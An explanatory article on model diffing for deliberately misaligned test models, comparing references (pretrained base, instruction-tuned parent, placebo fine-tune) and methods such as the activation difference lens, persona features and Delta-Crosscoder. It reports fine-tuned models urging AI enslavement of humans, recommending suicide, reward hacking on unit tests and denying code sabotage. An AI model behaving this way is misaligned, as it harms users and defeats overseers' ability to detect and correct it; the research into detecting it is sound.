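# Choosing the reference model when diffing a misaligned test model

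## What a model diff compares

Model diffing compares the internals of two related neural networks, most often a language model before and after further training. The name comes from software, where a "diff" tool lists the lines of a program that an update changed. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that programmers don't review an update by rereading a million lines of code when only fifty have changed. Researchers use model diffing to look for traits that training put into a model. They often test it on models they have deliberately made misaligned, because they already know what differences they should find.

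A software diff compares a new file with an obvious reference, the old file. A deliberately misaligned model has several possible references. Its builders can subtract the raw pretrained model, the chat model they started from, or a sibling they trained in the same way on harmless data. The choice can change the result, including whether the model appears to have moved towards misalignment or away from it.

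### From pretraining to a test model

A pretrained base is a network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. It continues text well but does not reliably answer requests. In instruction tuning, developers train it further on example conversations and on preferences between answers, until it behaves like an assistant that follows requests and refuses some of them. Many developers publish both versions, so Nakamura (2026) could compare Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*. The instruct model normally receives its input in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where each turn of the conversation begins. The pretrained base was not trained on this template.

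Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller dataset. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Many researchers use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes each weight matrix W₀ that it adapts and learns a correction alongside it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, with the rank r far smaller than d or k. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-32 correction to it needs about 262,000. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the starting model, and subtracting BA after training recovers that starting model. This is convenient for diffing because the adapter contains the whole difference in weights and the starting point of the fine-tune is known.

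A test model, called a "model organism" in the literature, is a model that researchers have fine-tuned to have a known misaligned trait. Its parent is the instruction-tuned model they started from. Knowing the trait makes diffing the two models useful, because it is hard to compare diffing methods objectively without knowing the right answer, as Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) point out in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*.

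Most of the misaligned test models discussed here rely on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave in broadly misaligned ways. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained unflagged security holes. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to a set of selected questions about 20% of the time, including claims that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Other groups have since produced the effect by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

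The fine-tune that makes a test model misaligned has several effects, all in the same weights. The intended disposition is the general tendency the builders wanted, such as a readiness to harm users on any subject. Domain effects are whatever the model picks up from the subject and format of the training data. For example, a model trained on thousands of medical answers may lean towards medicine. Generic effects are the changes that fine-tuning produces whether or not the data are misaligned.

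### Measuring the difference

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. For each token position, every layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, called an activation. The activation depends only on the token at that position and the tokens before it. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers, and each activation has 3,584 numbers.

The activation difference is the test model's vector minus the reference model's, at the same layer and position on the same input. A single difference reflects the particular sentence as well as the training, so researchers usually average:

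mean activation difference = average over inputs x of [h_test(x) − h_reference(x)]

Papers differ in which inputs and token positions they compare. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) used the first five tokens of 10,000 pretraining samples at the middle layer, averaging separately at each position. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho et al., 2026) used the last token of each of 115 neutral prompts. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) fed differences from individual inputs, without averaging, to a network trained to describe activations in words.

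Subtracting one model's vector from another's only makes sense if their entries correspond. The entries correspond at least roughly when both models have the same architecture and a common ancestor. Models with different architectures have no such correspondence, so the tool Anthropic describes for comparing them has to learn one.

The subtraction produces several thousand numbers, too many to read by eye. One remedy is to pick a direction in the space that represents something and measure how far the model moved along it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) builds a misalignment direction from 50 prompts, each with a misaligned and an aligned response. It averages the activations over each response, subtracts the aligned average from the misaligned one for each prompt, then averages these differences and scales the result to length 1. Nghiem and colleagues build seven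 such directions, including honesty and power-seeking, by running the same thirty questions under system prompts that embody a trait and system prompts that contradict it.

A direction of this kind is also a difference of means, so it is easy to confuse with the activation difference. But it compares one model's activations on two kinds of text, while the activation difference compares two models on the same text. The misaligned answers in those 50 pairs also differ from the aligned ones in content and style, and *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* warns that the direction may encode either.

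Let Δ be a mean activation difference and d a direction of length 1. The projection of Δ on d is the dot product Δ · d, the sum of the products of their matching entries. It measures how far the model moved along d, and is negative if the model moved the opposite way. Cosine similarity divides the projection by the length of Δ, giving a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the whole movement points the same way as d. So if d is a misalignment direction, a big shift with a small misaligned part can have a sizeable projection and a tiny cosine. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports both, and relies more on the cosine when comparing fine-tunes because the raw projection depends on both the direction and the size of a shift.

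Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine magnitude of about 0.017, so a cosine of 0.1 is well above chance. But real activations are concentrated in a limited part of the space, which raises raw cosines. For one pair of misalignment directions, Drake and Eberstadt got a cosine of about 0.80, and about 0.31 after correcting for this concentration.

The other common remedy is to break activations into named parts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features or latents, and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. A person or another model then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and names it. A crosscoder (defined in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, 2026) does this for several models together. It encodes their activations on the same token into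 one set of active features, then rebuilds each model's activation with a separate decoder, so every feature has one direction per model. If that direction has zero length in the reference model, the feature should be new in the test model, but in practice this rule gives false positives. When Dumas and colleagues compared the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma-2 2B, they found thousands of apparently chat-only features, most of which were actually present in both. They traced the error to the training penalty that keeps features sparse, and replaced it with a rule that keeps only the strongest features. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) also argues that existing crosscoder objectives are not sensitive enough to the subtle shifts left by narrow fine-tuning, a limitation that matters for test models.

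### Three references, three questions

All of these tools need a second model, and each choice of reference model asks something different.

- Subtract the pretrained base, and the question is what all the later training did, instruction tuning included.
- Subtract the parent, and the question is what this fine-tune did.
- Subtract a placebo fine-tune, and the question is what the misaligned content did. A placebo fine-tune is the parent trained with the same recipe on matched benign data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, for example, keep the prompts and swap the misaligned answers for aligned ones.

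A line of arithmetic ties the three together:

test − base = (parent − base) + (placebo − parent) + (test − placebo)

The parent and the placebo are each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. The identity is exact for mean activation differences if all four models read the same tokens and the researcher takes the same layer and positions from each. Researchers can easily break this condition without noticing. For example, Nakamura criticizes the usual base comparison because the instruction-tuned model reads its chat template while the pretrained base reads plain text.

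The first term, parent minus base, contains all the changes made by instruction tuning, including the assistant's manner, its refusals, and its handling of conversation. It is the same vector for every test model built on that parent, so it cannot help distinguish a misaligned fine-tune from a harmless one. It is probably also the largest of the three terms in most cases, because a chat model gets much more training than a small adapter.

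Placebo minus parent contains the generic effects of fine-tuning and the domain effects of the subject and format. The last term, test minus placebo, contains what the misaligned answers added. It is the closest of the three to the intended disposition, but it is still a mixture, because a model trained on bad medical advice learns the narrow habit of giving it as well as any broader malice. This term can also include accidents of training if the two runs differed in anything besides the data.

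The parent was trained from the base, and the placebo and the test model were each trained separately from the parent, so the terms don't all refer to successive stages of one model's training. The placebo represents what the test model would have become if it had been trained on benign data.

An invented example shows how far the answers can differ. Suppose activations have only two dimensions, a horizontal one for chat manner and style and a vertical one for misalignment. Let parent minus base be (40, −6), placebo minus parent be (10, 1), and test minus placebo be (1, 2).

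| Comparison | Difference | Projection on misalignment | Cosine with misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test minus base | (51, −3) | −3 | −0.06 |
| Test minus parent | (11, 3) | 3 | 0.26 |
| Test minus placebo | (1, 2) | 2 | 0.89 |

A researcher who used the pretrained base as the reference would report that the test model had moved slightly away from misalignment. One who used the parent would report a move of 3 towards it, and one who used the placebo would add that a third of that move also happens on benign data. All three would be correct. The projections add up (−6 + 1 + 2 = −3), but the cosines do not, because each is divided by a different length. A published cosine against one reference therefore cannot simply be converted into a cosine against another. Crosscoder features do not add up either, because a crosscoder learns a new dictionary for each pair of models.

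The placebo comparison is also a difference-in-differences, meaning one before-and-after change minus the corresponding change in a control. The test model's shift and the placebo's shift are both measured from the parent, so subtracting the second from the first cancels the parent and leaves test minus placebo. Nakamura uses the same term for a comparison that keeps the same two models throughout and uses a set of inputs as the control. It subtracts the average shift on benign factual questions from the shift on harmful requests.

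In some of their experiments, Betley et al. and Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned pretrained models directly. The starting point there is the pretrained base, so the first term is zero.

### Which model is "base"?

Many papers call the parent "base", including some whose parent is already instruction-tuned. Nghiem and colleagues extract their directions from what they call the base model and measure displacement from it, but their setup section lists the four main models as instruction-tuned. Domingues and colleagues, whose benchmark EMERGE scores behaviour rather than activations, say in their abstract that they track changes from base to fine-tuned models, but their scoring section identifies the baseline as the "instruction-tuned starting point". Minder and colleagues use "base" in their notation for parents that are mostly chat models. Blasi Núñez and colleagues use the word once for the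 pretrained Qwen2.5 and elsewhere for the instruction-tuned models they diff against.

Calling an instruct or chat model "base" is understandable when it sits under an adapter, since it is the base of that adapter. Some researchers use the word more strictly. Betley and colleagues define base models as pretrained models without any additional fine-tuning, and Nakamura, Dumas and colleagues, and Drake and Eberstadt all distinguish "base" from "instruct" or "chat".

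A reader therefore has to find out which model the researchers subtracted, and its name may not show whether it is instruction-tuned. Suffixes such as "Instruct" or "it" mark an instruction-tuned model, but Nghiem and colleagues list "Qwen 2.5 7B" without one and say only in the surrounding sentence that it is instruction-tuned. A reader who mistakes an instruction-tuned model for a base model will misjudge which terms of the identity a result contains. In Drake and Eberstadt, "Instruct minus base" is parent minus base and doesn't involve a test model. For most of the models in Minder and colleagues, "finetuned minus base" is test minus parent.

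## Comparing with the instruction-tuned parent

The parent is the usual reference for a misaligned test model, and there are good reasons for that. Both models read the same chat template and answer as assistants, so a researcher can give them identical tokens and expect sensible activations from each. They also share the assistant's manner and most of its refusals, which drop out of the subtraction. In the identity above, the first term disappears:

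test − parent = (placebo − parent) + (test − placebo)

The parent is also easy to obtain. If the test model was trained with a LoRA adapter, switching the adapter off recovers the parent exactly, so a researcher can run both models from one copy of the weights. If the test model was fully fine-tuned, its builders know which checkpoint they started from and can load it again.

What remains still includes the generic and domain effects, and in practice the domain effects can be the easiest part to see.

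### The activation difference lens

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (October 2025) introduced a simple method called the activation difference lens. The method assumes that the researcher has the models from before and after fine-tuning but does not know what data were used.

Minder and colleagues first do the subtraction described earlier, which gives one mean activation difference for each of the first five tokens of web text. The text is unrelated to the fine-tune, and at the first token a model has no earlier context. The five averages are therefore closer to a constant offset that the fine-tune adds whatever the input is, and can hardly be a reaction to the text's content.

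The second step turns each offset into words, mainly with a technique called Patchscope. The researchers write a prompt containing a token, an arrow and the same token again, then another such pair, and finally a placeholder. A model that follows this pattern repeats whatever comes last. The researchers multiply the offset by a scaling factor, insert it at the placeholder, and record which tokens the model predicts next. If the offset resembles the model's representation of "stocks", "stocks" should be among the predicted tokens. The scaling factor matters, so a language model picks from 30 candidates the one that gives the most coherent set of tokens.

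The third step is steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it writes. The researchers add a multiple of the offset to the test model at every token position as it answers 20 ordinary chat prompts. They use the largest multiple at which a grader model still rates the answers as coherent. The test model already contains the offset, so steering exaggerates the fine-tune's effects.

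The results are easy to read. For a Qwen2.5 7B model trained on risky financial advice, the top Patchscope tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers steered that model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced a pitch for high-growth stocks. For a Gemma 3 1B model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful", and the steered model answered the same joke prompt with something like the title of a baking manual. Across the models, a grader model that had been told what the fine-tuning was about judged between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens to be relevant to the fine-tuning data at the best of the five positions.

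### What the 91% measures

Minder and colleagues tried the lens on 33 test models built on seven parents. Only some of these models can be called misaligned. Six have emergent misalignment from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. In twenty others, the builders implanted a false fact using synthetic documents. Six play a game in which they hint at a secret word without revealing it, and one states a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

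To avoid relying on their own reading of the tokens, the researchers asked an agent based on GPT-5 to describe the purpose of each fine-tune. The agent received the top tokens for all five positions, along with steered and unsteered answers to the 20 prompts. In some runs it could also ask both models a few questions. A comparison agent received only ordinary answers and could ask questions. A grader model then scored each description from 1 to 5.

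| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With five questions, the agent with the lens named the broad objective of 30 of the 33 test models. The best chat-only agent, with 50 questions, named 39%. The agent with the lens did about as well on a subset of the false-fact models when the researchers subtracted the pretrained base instead of the parent, so the advantage isn't limited to using the parent as the reference.

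However, the 91% depends on what earns a grade of 2. For the six models with emergent misalignment, the agent had to identify either the topic of the training data, such as medicine, or that the advice was bad. An agent that reported "this model was fine-tuned on medical questions" and noticed nothing wrong would pass, even though that description would also be true of a placebo fine-tune on sound medical advice. Higher grades required the agent to identify both, along with the exact kind of data and the general misalignment. The agent reached a grade of 4 on fewer than a third of the 33 models.

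A diff against the parent can therefore reveal the training topic without showing a disposition. We would expect "stocks" and "investments" to appear after training on any large set of financial answers, including prudent ones. The steered text is better evidence because it contains advice to take more risk. But even that may be the narrow habit from the training data, exaggerated by steering, and need not involve a disposition to harm users on other subjects.

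The agent sometimes got further. Its description of the risky-finance model scored 5 and included a tendency to recommend extreme risks outside finance. But when the agent had only the lens results and could not ask questions, Minder and colleagues count it as reliably detecting bad training data or odd behaviour in three of the six models with emergent misalignment.

They also applied the lens to some harmless fine-tunes of Qwen2.5 VL 3B, a model that accepts images as well as text. Another group had adapted these to biomedical, food and satellite pictures. The traces were much weaker than in the 33 test models, probably because the training samples were less alike. Even so, an agent that had the lens and asked no questions was clearly better at describing the fine-tune than a chat-only agent with 50 questions. These models differ from the misaligned ones in parent, data and format, so they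 are not placebos for any of them, but the results show that the lens can pick up a fine-tune's subject when nothing is wrong with the training.

### Why the topic is so visible

Minder and colleagues suspect that the offset is a form of overfitting. If every training sample is about cakes, a model can reduce its training loss by representing "cakes" all the time, before it has read anything. They tested this by removing the offset and seeing what got worse. Let δ be the offset and P the projection onto its direction, so that P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖². At every position they replaced the test model's activation with

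P h_parent + (I − P) h_test

This restores the parent's value along one direction and leaves all the others as the fine-tune made them. On the fine-tuning documents, predictions got worse in all three models tested, so the offset had been helping them predict those documents. On ordinary web text, predictions improved in the Qwen and Llama models. They got slightly worse in the Gemma model, but about as much as when the researchers swapped unrelated directions, so the Gemma result is largely inconclusive.

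If the offset comes from samples that all share a subject, adding samples on other subjects should weaken it. The researchers kept 40,000 false-fact documents fixed and added between a tenth as much and twice as much web text. They measured the readable trace and how firmly the model had learned the false fact, using a score that combines multiple-choice questions, open questions and a comparison between a true and a false account.

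Even the smallest addition, one web sample for every ten documents, reduced the trace substantially. With equal amounts of web text and documents, the agents' average grades no longer rose above 2. With twice as much web text as documents, steered answers resembled the fine-tuning data about as little as they did at baseline, although some relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B. But the models also learned the false fact less well. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition reduced the trace to baseline but also lowered the belief score. The trade-off was considerably milder in the other two models.

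The mild cases are the informative ones for choosing a reference. Mixing in unrelated data could remove much of the trace while leaving most of the belief, so much of what the parent diff had shown was not the implanted belief. An empty readout is also weak evidence that a model has no implanted trait. These experiments used false facts, and a misaligned disposition may not survive mixing equally well. Minder and colleagues recommend that builders of test models mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the trait.

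### Ranking features by how much they rise

Comparing with the parent can also show which features fine-tuning made more active. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this with GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's pretraining data. They then applied it to the ordinary chat version of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and subtracted the parent's feature activations from the fine-tuned model's.

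For each feature they computed

rise = average activation in the test model − average activation in the parent

over 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They ranked the features by this rise, averaged over nine test models, and took the top 1,000. Then they steered GPT-4o with each one to see which features actually produced misaligned behaviour, and kept the ten strongest.

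The most effective feature was called the "toxic persona". In pretraining text, it is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the test models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or satire.

Wang and colleagues number each feature by its rank, and the toxic persona is number 10. None of the nine features that rose more made the final list, but number 573 did. A large change from the parent was therefore a poor guide to what was driving the misalignment, and much of the selection depended on the steering test. Some of the features that rose most may well reflect generic or domain effects, although the ranking alone isn't enough to establish this.

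Both methods compared against the parent, but this one found personas while the activation difference lens mostly found topics. The inputs are one likely reason, because prompts that invite misbehaviour give a misaligned model more chance to misbehave than the opening words of random web pages do. The nine test models also covered different subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and code, so averaging across them would dilute a feature for car parts that rose in only one. The steering test also removed features that didn't affect misalignment, even if they had changed.

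The results still reflected some of the training data's style. Wang and colleagues made two kinds of bad advice, one obviously wrong, often cartoonishly so, and one with subtler, more technical errors. Fine-tuning on the obvious kind tended to activate two satire and sarcasm features, while the subtle kind tended to activate a feature for understatement. Of the nine models used for the ranking, one was trained on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice, so it isn't surprising that sarcasm is prominent in the list.

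### The control runs

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on good data. For each of eight advice domains, they generated 6,000 user questions and had GPT-4o write correct answers and the two kinds of incorrect answers. For code, they generated secure and insecure solutions to the same requests. The models trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. Across these domains, the change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones.

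These runs are effectively placebo fine-tunes, and they rule out the possibility that any fine-tune on medical questions would activate the toxic persona just as much. But they only check features that the comparison with GPT-4o had already identified. The ranking itself subtracts only the parent's activations, so a feature that rose equally after training on correct and incorrect advice would still rank high, even though it has nothing to do with the misaligned content.

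The same toxic persona feature could give an early warning of misalignment. It was already substantially more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. In the mixtures the researchers tried, misaligned behaviour appeared only when the share of bad data reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. The results were similar for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. A GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of cheating on unit tests also scored 0%, but the feature was more active in it than in a control model trained on honest solutions.

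Other benign data gave less clear results. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on datasets written by humans, including programming problems, code from public repositories and answers to mathematics questions. After only five to ten training steps, the models could become incoherent and misaligned. Models trained on the flawed datasets scored only slightly higher than those trained on the benign versions. When the researchers counted only models below a limit on incoherence, misalignment was under 1% for every dataset. They think the combination of incoherence and misalignment is probably a different effect from emergent misalignment.

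For the less coherent models, the run on secure code shows that most of the rise in misalignment after training on vulnerable code would have happened anyway. Anyone who compared one of these models with its parent alone could easily have missed this, because misalignment rose from nearly nothing to a moderate or high score, which looks like the original emergent misalignment result.

### Delta-Crosscoder

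A crosscoder can miss the subtle changes from a narrow fine-tune because it learns to reconstruct activations accurately, and the test model and its parent share nearly everything in their activations. The few features that changed contribute little to the reconstruction error, so the crosscoder tends to use its limited number of active features to represent what the two models have in common.

*Delta-Crosscoder* adds a term to the training objective that rewards rebuilding the difference itself. With Δ for the activation difference and z for the active features, the term is

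‖Δ − (W_test − W_ref) z_unshared‖²

where W_test and W_ref are the two models' decoders. The method reserves 20% of the dictionary for features that both models share and excludes them from this term, so only the unshared features can explain a difference. It also uses text that makes differences more likely to appear. Each model answers 100,000 prompts, and both models then read all the answers.

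After training, the method ranks the unshared features by how much their directions differ in length between the two models and examines the top three. It succeeds on a test model if at least one of the three changes the relevant behaviour under steering and is most active on related text. By this standard, Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all 10 test models. The next best crosscoder method, which designates shared features but lacks the new term, succeeded on 6. It failed on all three Llama models with emergent misalignment and one of the two false-fact models.

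*Delta-Crosscoder* calls its reference the "base" model, but it is almost certainly the parent. The starting models the paper names include Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The reference also behaves like an assistant. When asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F for cakes, it correctly disagreed. The 10 out of 10 result therefore applies to diffs against the parent, and doesn't show how well the method would work on the much larger difference from a pretrained base.

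In the six models with emergent misalignment, the method found two features that mattered. One controlled refusals and the other controlled misalignment. The effects of the misalignment feature partly reflected the training data. Steering with it pushed the risky-finance models towards speculative investments and made the extreme-sports models dismissive of safety. But in the bad-medicine models, it often produced risky financial or generally harmful suggestions, with little explicit medical advice. This is better evidence of a general disposition, since finance was not the subject of those models' training.

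To check for false alarms, the researchers ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. No feature stood out: on a scale where 0.5 means equal length in both models, the values ranged from 0.492 to 0.506. This shows that the method doesn't report differences between identical models, but the test is an easy one, because their activation difference is exactly zero, while any real fine-tune produces some difference. A placebo fine-tune on harmless data would have shown whether the method also finds strong features there, and how different they look from those in the misaligned model.

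### Traits the parent already has

Everything a parent diff measures is a change, so a trait that was there before the fine-tune can vanish from it. Suppose a direction d represents some misaligned trait, the parent's average activation along d is t, and the fine-tune adds s. Then

(test − parent) · d = (t + s) − t = s

The diff shows only how much of the trait the fine-tune adds (s), so it doesn't depend on how much the parent already had (t). If s is zero, the diff shows no change in the trait, however misaligned both models are. If the fine-tune weakens the trait without removing it, the diff shows a move away from misalignment even though the model is still misaligned.

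The other parent-based methods also miss the trait. Wang and colleagues rank features by how much their activation rises during fine-tuning, so a feature that is equally active before and after has a rise of zero and falls far below the top 1,000. In a crosscoder, such a feature is shared, with directions of similar length in both models. Delta-Crosscoder's extra term is designed to exclude shared features from the difference it describes.

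Wang and colleagues found such a parent in a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request and never trained to refuse harmful ones. Before any further fine-tuning, it scored 7% on their misalignment test. About half of the misaligned answers recommended suicide to users who had asked harmless questions about personal problems. The researchers had not known about this behaviour and think it was probably an unintended result of the helpful-only training.

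Fine-tuning this model on good synthetic advice or code lowered its misalignment score or left it about the same. In a run where the score stayed about the same, a comparison with the parent would correctly show that the fine-tune had not made the model more misaligned. But someone who concluded from this that the model was safe would miss a dangerous behaviour it shares with its parent.

Benign human-written data, by contrast, raised the misalignment score to as much as three times the parent's level, while the model stayed coherent and its bad answers were still mostly of the kinds the parent already gave. Diffing against the parent would show this increase but not the misalignment already present in the parent. At three times the parent's rate, a third of the misaligned answers are inherited, and the rest come from an existing trait strengthened by data with no misaligned content. A researcher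 who saw only the increase might reasonably suspect that the data had taught the model something new.

If a feature is more active in the fine-tuned model than in its parent, fine-tuning strengthened the feature but may not have created it. Steering with the toxic persona feature could make the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering with the misalignment features that *Delta-Crosscoder* found did the same to the parents it tested. These directions evidently existed in the parents before fine-tuning, though they were rarely active.

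Inherited traits are a particular risk when builders train a test model in stages. Suppose they first fine-tune a model to sabotage code, then add a second adapter that teaches it to deny doing so. Switching off the second adapter recovers the sabotaging model exactly, but subtracting that model from the final one leaves only the denial. To see the sabotage, a researcher needs a reference from before the first stage. If an inherited trait came from instruction tuning, as it probably did in the helpful-only GPT-4o, the reference has to be the pretrained base or a checkpoint between the base and the instruction-tuned model.

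## Comparing with the pretrained base

Subtracting the pretrained base can bring back a trait that the parent comparison cancels. Split the parent's average activation along a trait direction d into the base's value, b, and what instruction tuning added, a. If the misaligned fine-tune then adds s,

(test − base) · d = (b + a + s) − b = a + s

If instruction tuning accidentally taught the parent a bad habit, as it probably did with the helpful-only GPT-4o, the habit appears in a, together with every other change instruction tuning made along d. The base's value b cancels whether the researcher subtracts the base or the parent, so neither comparison shows a trait the model picked up in pretraining.

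### What instruction tuning puts into the difference

Dumas and colleagues looked for features that are much stronger in the chat version of Gemma-2 2B than in its pretrained base. One of them responds to false statements by the user. Its activation was about 48 on the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and zero on the claim that it is in Paris. Another responds to personal questions, with an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?". Several others concern refusal, including separate ones for harmful instructions and for stereotypes. Steering with these refusal features made the model refuse to explain how to make cheese. The chat template's markers were also very important to the chat-specific features.

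Dumas and colleagues also replaced the base model's layers with the matching chat layers, a few at a time. With half the layers replaced, the hybrid followed instructions, but when asked who trained it, it said it was ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. It correctly identified itself as Google's Gemma only once the replacement reached layers 20 to 25. They presume that the chat layers represent "I am a chatbot" and that the remaining base layers turn this into the chatbot most common in the pretraining text.

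None of this has anything to do with a later misaligned fine-tune, but all of it is in test minus base.

How much a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version appear to differ depends on the inputs. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compared models by finding, for each text in a set, the ten other texts with the most similar activations at a given layer, then measuring how often the same ten came up for both models. On web text, the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B agreed strongly at matching depths. On prompts from a test of instruction-following, they agreed much less in the later layers.

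This suggests that a base diff on ordinary web text contains less of the effect of instruction tuning than one on chat prompts. The two models evidently organise web text in much the same way, but the comparison could miss a constant offset between them, which is the kind of difference the activation difference lens reads. Adding the same vector to every activation moves all the points together and can leave their neighbours largely unchanged.

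### When the base is the right reference

The simplest case is a test model that its builders trained directly from the base, where the comparison measures the fine-tune alone.

In other cases the researcher has no better option than the base. A developer may release a pretrained base and a finished model but nothing in between, or the test model's parent may no longer be available. The base is then usable, as long as the researcher remembers that most of the difference probably has nothing to do with the misaligned data.

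A researcher may also want to know whether a trait arose in instruction tuning or in pretraining. This requires the base model, but subtracting it is not enough, because b cancels out in the subtraction.

### The chat-template confound

When the instruct model is given its chat template and the pretrained base is given plain text, the difference between them reflects both training and formatting. Nakamura measured how much this matters for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, each paired with its instruct version.

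For each pair, Nakamura took 200 harmful requests and recorded both models' activations at the last token of each prompt. Nakamura then subtracted the base model's activations from the instruct model's, which gave a matrix with one column per prompt. Nakamura built this matrix in four ways and computed the effective rank of each version, which is the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the matrix's total squared size. A low effective rank means instruction tuning shifted the activations for all the prompts in a few common directions.

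The table gives the effective ranks, averaged over layers. Most are approximate because they were converted from the rank-to-dimension ratios that Nakamura reports.

| Variant | What it subtracts | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Instruct with template, minus base on plain text | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| Template-controlled | Instruct with template, minus base with template | 12 | 17 | 16 |
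| Within-aligned | Instruct with template, minus instruct on plain text | 54 | 60 | 40 |
| Difference-in-differences | Template-controlled, minus the average template-controlled shift on benign questions | 41 | 43 | 59 |

Giving both models the template cuts the effective rank by a factor of 3.9 in Llama, 2.0 in Gemma and 2.2 in Qwen. Nakamura concludes that much of what the naive version attributes to alignment is really chat formatting. (The paper's recommendations describe the naive version as overstating how concentrated the shift is, but a higher effective rank means a less concentrated one.)

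The confound is real, but the factor of 2.0 to 3.9 doesn't measure what share of the shift comes from formatting. Effective rank measures how varied the columns are, not how large they are. With plain text, the last token is whatever ends the request, so it differs from prompt to prompt, while with the template it is probably the same marker every time. That difference alone would make the naive columns more varied.

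Matching the template does not remove the effect of formatting either. When Nakamura subtracted the average column from the template-controlled matrix, its effective rank rose to between 76 and 80 in all three families. The rank had been low largely because every prompt shared one big shift, which a single direction could account for. Nakamura attributes this shift to leftover formatting. That makes sense, because the base model now receives the same markers as the instruct model but was never trained to use them.

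A low effective rank isn't a sign of safety training either. Nakamura ran the same calculation on Llama and Gemma for contrasts unrelated to safety, such as English against French and questions against statements. Their effective ranks were only 1.9 to 2.7 times higher than those for harmful requests.

It still makes sense to give the test model and the base identical tokens when diffing them, but the result will likely include the base's response to an unfamiliar format.

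### Subtracting control inputs

The difference-in-differences variant in the table is meant to remove any shift that harmful and harmless prompts share. Nakamura tested it against the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues defined as the instruct model's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. Removing this direction stops a model from refusing. The table gives the cosine between the refusal direction and the top direction of each matrix.

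| Variant | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Template-controlled | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Difference-in-differences | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Matching the template makes almost no difference here, but subtracting the control inputs raises the cosine from 0.18–0.39 to 0.50–0.86. Nakamura describes this as recovering the refusal direction.

Part of the agreement is built in, however. Write I_h and I_c for the instruct model's average activations on the harmful and control prompts, and B_h and B_c for the base's. The refusal direction is

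r = I_h − I_c

and the average column of the difference-in-differences matrix is

(I_h − B_h) − (I_c − B_c) = (I_h − I_c) − (B_h − B_c) = r − q

where q is the same harmful-minus-harmless contrast in the base. The target r is therefore one of the two terms in the thing being compared with it. If the base did not distinguish the two sets of prompts at all, q would be zero and the cosine would be exactly 1.

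The cosine between r and r − q stays high even when q is large and unrelated to r. If q is perpendicular to r, the cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71, when q is as long as r, and 0.89 when q is half as long. With q as long as r, the cosine falls to Qwen's 0.50 when the two contrasts are 60 degrees apart. Nakamura used the matrix's top direction rather than its average column. The two needn't match exactly, but they should be close when the prompts share a substantial shift. The reported cosines of 0.50 to 0.86 are therefore in the range we would expect from the setup of the comparison, and the near-zero cosine of two random directions is the wrong baseline for them.

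The result shows that a shift common to all prompts was obscuring the difference between harmful and harmless ones, but it is weak evidence that comparing with the base located refusal. The instruct model alone is enough to compute the refusal direction, r. The base contributes only the −q term, which can only leave the cosine at 1 or lower it. A high cosine also can't show whether instruction tuning created the contrast or amplified one that the base already had, because r − q points the same way as r if q is a shorter vector in the same direction.

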